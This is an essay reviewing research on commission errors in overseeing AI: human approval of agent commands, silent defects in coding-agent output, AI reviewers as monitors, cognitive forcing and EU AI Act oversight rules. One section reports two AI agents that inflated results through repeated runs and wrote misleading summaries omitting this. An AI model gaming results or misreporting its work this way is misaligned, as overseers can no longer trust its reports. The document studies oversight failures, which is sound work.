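Measuring how often people accept wrong output depends on having requests that are known to be bad. In a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, so the acceptance rate was about 86%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

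An acceptance rate of 86% is among the highest in any experiment with current AI. Hardly any of these errors would have happened without the AI, since the testers had no reason to type such a command themselves, whereas many of the wrong diagnoses in medical experiments would have happened anyway. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change that replaces human approval. The decline over a session fits the idea that approving becomes a habit. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late may partly have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

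Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more closely, which seems likely because plans come up less often and concern what the user wants. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. A user can reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, people who edited good plans made them worse.

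Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions individually and still oversee it closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to stopping the ones they object to, which works only while they are watching.

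### The agent's own evidence

Many users don't watch agents as they work. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that when people hand a whole task to an agent, verification relies less on the person and more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots.

Some of this evidence is more reliable than an agent's own report. If the treasurer runs a test and it passes, the program did produce the expected answer. But if the agent chose the test, it also chose the expected answer. An agent that has the club's refund rules wrong will probably write a program that gets refunds wrong and a test that expects the wrong balance. The test then passes because both contain the same mistake, much as two hospital systems can give matching results because both use the same outdated kidney result.

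Skitka's students had gauges that did not depend on the aid. The treasurer could create a similar check by working out one member's balance by hand, but she would then be doing part of the job she had delegated.

An agent's summary can also mislead by omission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of a report by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of two agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips to invent a better technique for training AI models. Neither came close to matching a recent human invention, but both reported inflated results.

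When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so anyone who repeats a useless method and keeps the best score will seem to have improved on it. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. In the transcripts, both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

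Owen and Bye say the agents' write-ups weren't directly untrue. They described the new methods in detail without making clear that those methods did little or were based on existing work. A reader could therefore find no false statement and still reach the wrong conclusion. The evidence against that conclusion was in the records of the runs and the agents' reasoning, and the researchers had to check each result themselves. One task with two agents can't show how common such write-ups are, but it does show that reading a capable agent's detailed account doesn't replace checking its logs.

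### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle a finished result by giving 36 participants, most with intermediate skills, a coding agent and six short Python tasks. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct program, one that failed visibly and one with a silent defect.

Participants had to run a set of hidden checks before handing in a program. Programs with visible failures did not pass, and a comment explained the problem. Programs with silent defects passed, although they broke one of the written requirements. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

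One task was much like the treasurer's. The program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the balance would not have been zero, as it should have been.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about these programs as about the ones they fixed. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They averaged 5.8 minutes on unresolved defects and 10.8 on resolved ones, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

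Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each case. The 43 failures broke down at different points:

| Where the checking stopped | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Did something more, but only in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
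| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Of these cases, 29 are clear commission errors, in which people accepted the program without any specific check of their own. They make up 41% of the 71 silent defects. The five participants who tested a different risk are closer to the pathologist who checks a slide and sees nothing wrong. The five who overlooked evidence they had produced resemble the students who opened the spacecraft's readings without taking them in. The last four had rejected the agent's output but had no repair for it.

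The 23 general checks are probably the most typical of how people work with agents. The participants who made them were active and may well have felt that they had verified the program. But an agent that overlooked a requirement once can overlook it again when asked to check, and the program already handled the supplied example.

Participants checked beyond the compulsory test in about nine cases out of ten in both rounds. Their checks were better in the second round, when they recognised 54.3% of the defects, up from 30.6% in the first. They had seen their results after the first round, and one reported suspecting a trap as a result. Outside a laboratory, people are seldom told which defects they missed, so the first-round figure may be the better guide to ordinary work.

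Beginning programmers fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different overall rate. The study also had no group working without the agent, so it can't show how many such defects people would have put into their own code.

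### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made participants check more closely and that a single correct program was enough to undo this effect.

This result is weak because the second group had only six people. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of the silent defects. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect wears off, their rate should return to roughly 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance could explain much of the gap. The particular tasks could explain some of it, although the difference remained significant after adjusting for their difficulty.

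In the spacecraft experiment, the effect of one early failure lasted the whole session. The results may differ because those students had to check the readings themselves, whereas here the compulsory checks caught the visible failure. Participants may have learned to distrust the agent, but they may also have learned to trust the checks, which would not help them notice the next silent defect.

### An AI as the reviewer

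If people approve nearly everything an AI agent asks to do, a developer can have a second AI review the requests instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software, all do this. OpenAI also has an AI review every code change within the company. To make this reviewer practical for engineers to use, OpenAI accepted that it would miss somewhat more defects.

Human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of them, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. An earlier version did worse on real cases, letting through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated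 this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to make a bad decision. The treasurer, by contrast, usually reads the explanation and skips the commands.

An AI reviewer can still defer to other sources. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to judge whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safeguard was present, and others were false alarms that an existing one was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 judgements.

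False assurances lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. In their answers, the models typically responded to an alarm by looking for the safeguard and finding it, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact and looked no further, which may explain the difference. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

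When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each false assurance separately, it refuted 76% of them, so it was able to catch most of them. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute than false alarms, because a model can disprove an alarm by finding one safeguard but has to rule out every possible safeguard to disprove an assurance. The pattern also varied between models. One disputed assurances more often than alarms, and another judged nearly everything unsafe whatever the notes said.

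The message "all tests passed" reassures someone overseeing an agent. The programmers had a comment to follow up when the checks failed, but little reason to keep looking when the checks passed. An AI reviewer that accepted the same message would add a second approval without any independent evidence.

### Errors that no person accepts

Liu and Gao apply the idea of automation bias to the models themselves. It fits the models' behaviour, since they followed wrong notes even when they had the code that contradicted those notes. Researchers can calculate how often an AI reviewer accepts wrong output the same way they do for a person.

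Human testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but Anthropic's reviewer did not, so the usual explanations of fatigue and growing habit fit its misses poorly. Responsibility is also hard to assign to the reviewer. If the fault lies in neglecting a duty to exercise judgement, as Jovchevski and colleagues argue, it presumably belongs to the people who chose the reviewer and decided what it may approve.

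People who let an AI reviewer approve an agent's actions accept a policy, not an individual output. A programmer who knows that the reviewer misses some dangerous actions can reasonably use it on a hobby project that she has backed up. A programmer who did the same with a hospital's live database would be reckless, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But neither programmer makes a commission error when the reviewer lets a bad command through, because neither saw the command, just as the doctor never saw the order. It therefore seems clearest to report the AI reviewer's misses separately.

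A person usually gets involved again when the agent delivers its result. Suppose the treasurer's agent, with an AI reviewer's approval, deletes this year's payment records along with the old files and then reports that the clean-up is complete. The treasurer did not accept the deletion, but she makes a commission error if she accepts the report without opening the folder.

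## What reduces commission errors

The treasurer could avoid her error by opening the folder, so the obvious remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tested this in a second study, using the same flight simulation and three versions of the training. Of the 144 students, some worked alone and some in pairs.

| What the training said about checking | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Acceptance rate for wrong output |
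|---|---|---|
| Students can check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| Students must check every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| Students must check every directive, because people tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Ordering operators to check is meant to prevent the first route to acceptance, in which they never look at the evidence. The order alone made no significant difference, although with 32 crews in each condition the study could have missed a modest benefit. When students were also taught about the two errors, the number of wrong directives they followed fell by a third. Skitka reports that this combination did significantly better than the order alone, but that result looks uncertain because a rough calculation from her figures gives a difference of 0.72 errors, with a margin of about 0.95 either way. The order and the teaching clearly helped together, but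 it is harder to say how much each contributed.

The students started the task minutes after their training, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last for months. The training had no effect on omission errors. It seems to have made students more suspicious of the directives without making them watch the gauges more closely in general.

Two other measures, a prompt to verify and a second crew member, had no detectable effect. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, right or wrong, so they couldn't use it to tell which ones needed checking. In the two-person crews, a co-pilot helped to monitor the screen while working through multiplication problems. Both students saw the same directive at the same moment, and each could assume that the other was checking it. This is a weak second opinion, and two people who judged each case separately might do better.

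### Letting people see the aid fail

Seeing an aid fail during training may reduce commission errors more than a warning that it can fail. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people in the simulated spacecraft. Some met wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might make mistakes. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis, and that those who had never seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses less thoroughly. There were only about five errors in total, too few to show much about whether the training reduced them. The team's later, larger experiment provides better evidence that the method works, because an early failure cut the number of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from nine to two.

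The benefit of seeing an AI fail seemed to disappear quickly among the programmers who used a coding agent. Organisations could respond by continuing to show people failures. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that organisations plant known errors among the outputs their staff review and measure how many the staff catch. Airports do something similar when X-ray machines add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag.

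Suppose a claims assessor reviews 50 outputs a day from an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. She meets a real error about once every 20 working days, so she has little reason to expect one. Planting one error a day would make errors about 20 times as common. It would also let the organisation estimate how often she accepts errors, a figure organisations usually lack. If she accepted 30 of 100 planted errors, her acceptance rate would be between about 21% and 39%.

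Planted errors have to be harmless, so a hospital would need to use fictitious patients or hold the session away from the ward. They also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. If the planted doses are absurd and the real errors are subtle, the hospital will overestimate how well staff catch real errors.

### Accountability

Students who felt that they could off-load responsibility onto the aid followed more of its wrong directives, so holding them accountable might reduce these errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study, however, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Perhaps the pilots already felt accountable for the aircraft,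 whereas students in a laboratory normally have no such responsibility.

Accountability should reduce commission errors caused by skipped checks more than those with other causes. A doctor who knows that someone will review her decisions has a reason to open the blood test results, but she could still misread them.

Liability can also make people more likely to accept AI output. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI's diagnosis is wrong and hers is right, and a 40% chance of the reverse. Her patient is better off if she overrides the AI. But if a mistake made against the AI's advice would cost her five times as much as one made in agreement with it, her expected cost is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for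 overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting. A doctor who considers only her own position will accept the advice, and telling her to be more vigilant would not help, because she already believes the advice is probably wrong.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes the operator think about the case before or while the AI's output arrives. It should help with all three routes to commission errors, because an operator who has reached her own conclusion has looked at the evidence, has probably taken some of it in, and can weigh that conclusion against the AI's answer.

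The best-known positive result comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it was wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, which was visible in the photograph.

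Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One version of this design also included a note on the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Other workers used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
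|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing lowered the acceptance rate by 16 points, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the result supports cognitive forcing in general more than it supports answering first.

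The last row hides a possible cost. Forcing helped a good deal when the AI was wrong but barely changed the overall score, so people must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions can be estimated from the table:

immediate suggestion: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 72%

cognitive forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67%

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong and lowered it by five when the suggestion was right. These effects cancel out when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. The five-point loss is a rough inference from rounded averages and may be partly chance. But it suggests that forcing is most justified where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting its errors does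 far more harm than rejecting its good advice.

Users may also resist designs that reduce commission errors. The more people liked and trusted their version of the interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks designs by customer satisfaction could easily drop the useful ones.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. In research described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. But a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no benefit from answering first. According to Neely, 48 doctors classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last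 block, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first.

The AI was always wrong in that block, so doctors could answer correctly only by rejecting its output. The acceptance rate was therefore at most 48% among the doctors who answered first and at most 35% among the others. Only six of the 48 doctors volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 agreed when asked directly.

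### Why answering first may have failed

A first answer protects an operator only if it is right and she keeps it. When the AI is wrong, roughly:

share correct at the end = share correct at first × share of those correct answers that she keeps

A final score of 52% could mean that the doctors deferred too much, starting out right 90% of the time and then giving up more than four in ten of their correct answers. It could also mean that they mostly couldn't classify the sounds, starting out right only 60% of the time and giving up about one in eight. The second explanation seems quite plausible, because heart sounds are hard to interpret and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block. In the meal photographs, by contrast, the ingredient the AI missed was clearly visible on the plate.

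This could explain why answering first did not help, but not why it seemed to do harm. The doctors who answered first may have lost confidence. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct answer they gave, and they might have concluded that their hearing was at fault, especially if the AI had seemed reliable at the start. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first may instead have treated it as a suggestion to test against the recording.

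Chance could also explain the result. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 doctors, and 38% of all participants were still in training, so a few weak or strong listeners could have moved the averages a lot. The AI's sudden failure was also unlike ordinary use. The trial is good evidence that answering first doesn't reliably protect people when an AI fails, but much weaker evidence that it makes them perform worse.

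*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another disappointing result, from an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy such thinking, although both groups improved on the question of which ingredient to remove.

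With agents, answering first is often impractical. The treasurer would have to write the program herself before looking at the agent's version, and then she wouldn't need the agent. A less demanding alternative is to make her answer questions about the agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to consider the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

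Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task more mentally demanding. Combining them with what-if questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a remedy based on users' preferences.

A useful question for the treasurer might be whether the plan assumes that nobody ever gets a refund. This directs her to a specific fact that she knows and the agent may not. But it works only if someone or something identifies the right assumption, and an agent that has overlooked refunds entirely may not list that assumption.

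### Explanations that help people check

Explanations often make wrong AI output more convincing, even though seeing the AI's reasons should help a reader spot bad ones. The workers who received immediate explanations with the meal photographs did far worse than those without AI when the AI was wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians led by Sarah Jabbour. The clinicians' diagnoses of patients with acute respiratory failure became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss.

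Whether people catch an AI's errors seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is harder to check because the doctor still has to interpret the patch and decide whether the AI should have been looking there, so the highlight saves effort only if she can recognise what it shows.

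On the rational view of checking, people check when the expected benefit exceeds the effort. A good explanation reduces that effort. If an AI tells a doctor "The standard dose is appropriate because kidney function is normal", she must either accept the claim or search for the test result herself. "Kidney function was normal on 14 March last year", shown beside the newer test, is less persuasive but more useful, because she can see at a glance that the AI relied on an old result.

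### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating is meant to help users check the outputs most likely to be wrong, whereas a "Verify" prompt appears with every output. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing study, pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families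 produced the ratings.

Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the ratings made no difference on the three cases with good advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points, which would be a large improvement from ratings that take seconds to read. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic lights from that of the benchmark figure, since the same doctors got both, but only the lights distinguished one case from another.

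The planted errors may have made the lights look more effective than they would be in a clinic. Other models can often detect a mistake that a researcher inserts into one model's answer, because they would not have made it themselves. But models trained on similar data can share natural mistakes, so all three might approve a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would see a green light next to it. The lights would then reduce the number of errors she accepts but make the remaining ones harder to reject. A trial that used the model's own errors would show how serious this problem is.

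### Reducing what the machine does

A hospital can also lower the level of automation. If the aid displays a dated kidney result instead of recommending a dose, the doctor has to do the reasoning herself. People seem to resist wrong information somewhat better than wrong recommendations, but the doctor also loses the aid's good advice.

In a hypothetical example, an aid recommends 1,000 doses, 20 of them wrong. A doctor accepts 12 of the wrong doses and makes ten errors of her own on the rest, for 22 wrong doses in total. If the aid instead gives her only information, it misleads her in six of those 20 cases, and she makes 30 mistakes in the other 980. Commission errors halve, but wrong doses rise from 22 to 36. If each decision also takes 20 seconds longer, she needs more than five extra hours. The result would reverse if the doctor were better than the aid, but a hospital should compare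 total errors, and the harm each kind of error does, before it removes a recommendation.

Requiring consent instead of allowing a veto protects against orders that nobody reads, but it delays good ones. It does little to improve judgement, and too many requests can make judgement worse. An agent might take 1,000 actions in a session, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about every action and its user catches 5% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, she stops one every two sessions on average. If it asks about only 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17%, as the testers did early on, she stops between one and two per session on average. Asking less often works better here, but both results are poor. For actions that nobody can undo, it seems safer to deny the agent the necessary access than to rely on the user to refuse.

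Removing the reward for haste may also help, as the fixed waiting time seemed to do in the study by Lorenz and colleagues. A hospital could disable the "approve" button until the doctor has opened the blood test. She could still approve without reading it, so requiring her to enter the kidney result would be better, since it is difficult to type a number without noticing it.

### What European law requires

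Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in recruitment, policing and medical devices. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

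These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

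Awareness alone offers modest protection. The students who had just learned about commission errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and faulty advice still misled doctors with AI training in Qazi's first trial. The ability to override the system also offers limited protection, because operators use it only after they suspect an error.

A defender of Article 14 could fairly reply that awareness is one of several requirements, and that the main duty is to build a system people can oversee effectively. A maker would do more to meet that duty by showing the new blood test beside the recommended dose than by adding a warning about automation bias. Much therefore depends on what counts as effective oversight. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured procedures for overriding the AI. The procedures may help, but the dashboards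 could increase acceptance if they give reasons that doctors can't easily check.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. Because the check is required even when nobody is suspicious, it can prevent errors that awareness alone would not. It would still achieve little if both people only compared the same two photographs. That might not have helped in the Lipps case, because her face did resemble the suspect's and the evidence that cleared her was at a bank.

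Most of the standards that will explain how to comply are unfinished. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The drafters could still require makers to test each system with its intended users, include realistic errors in the outputs, and publish the share of those errors that users accept.
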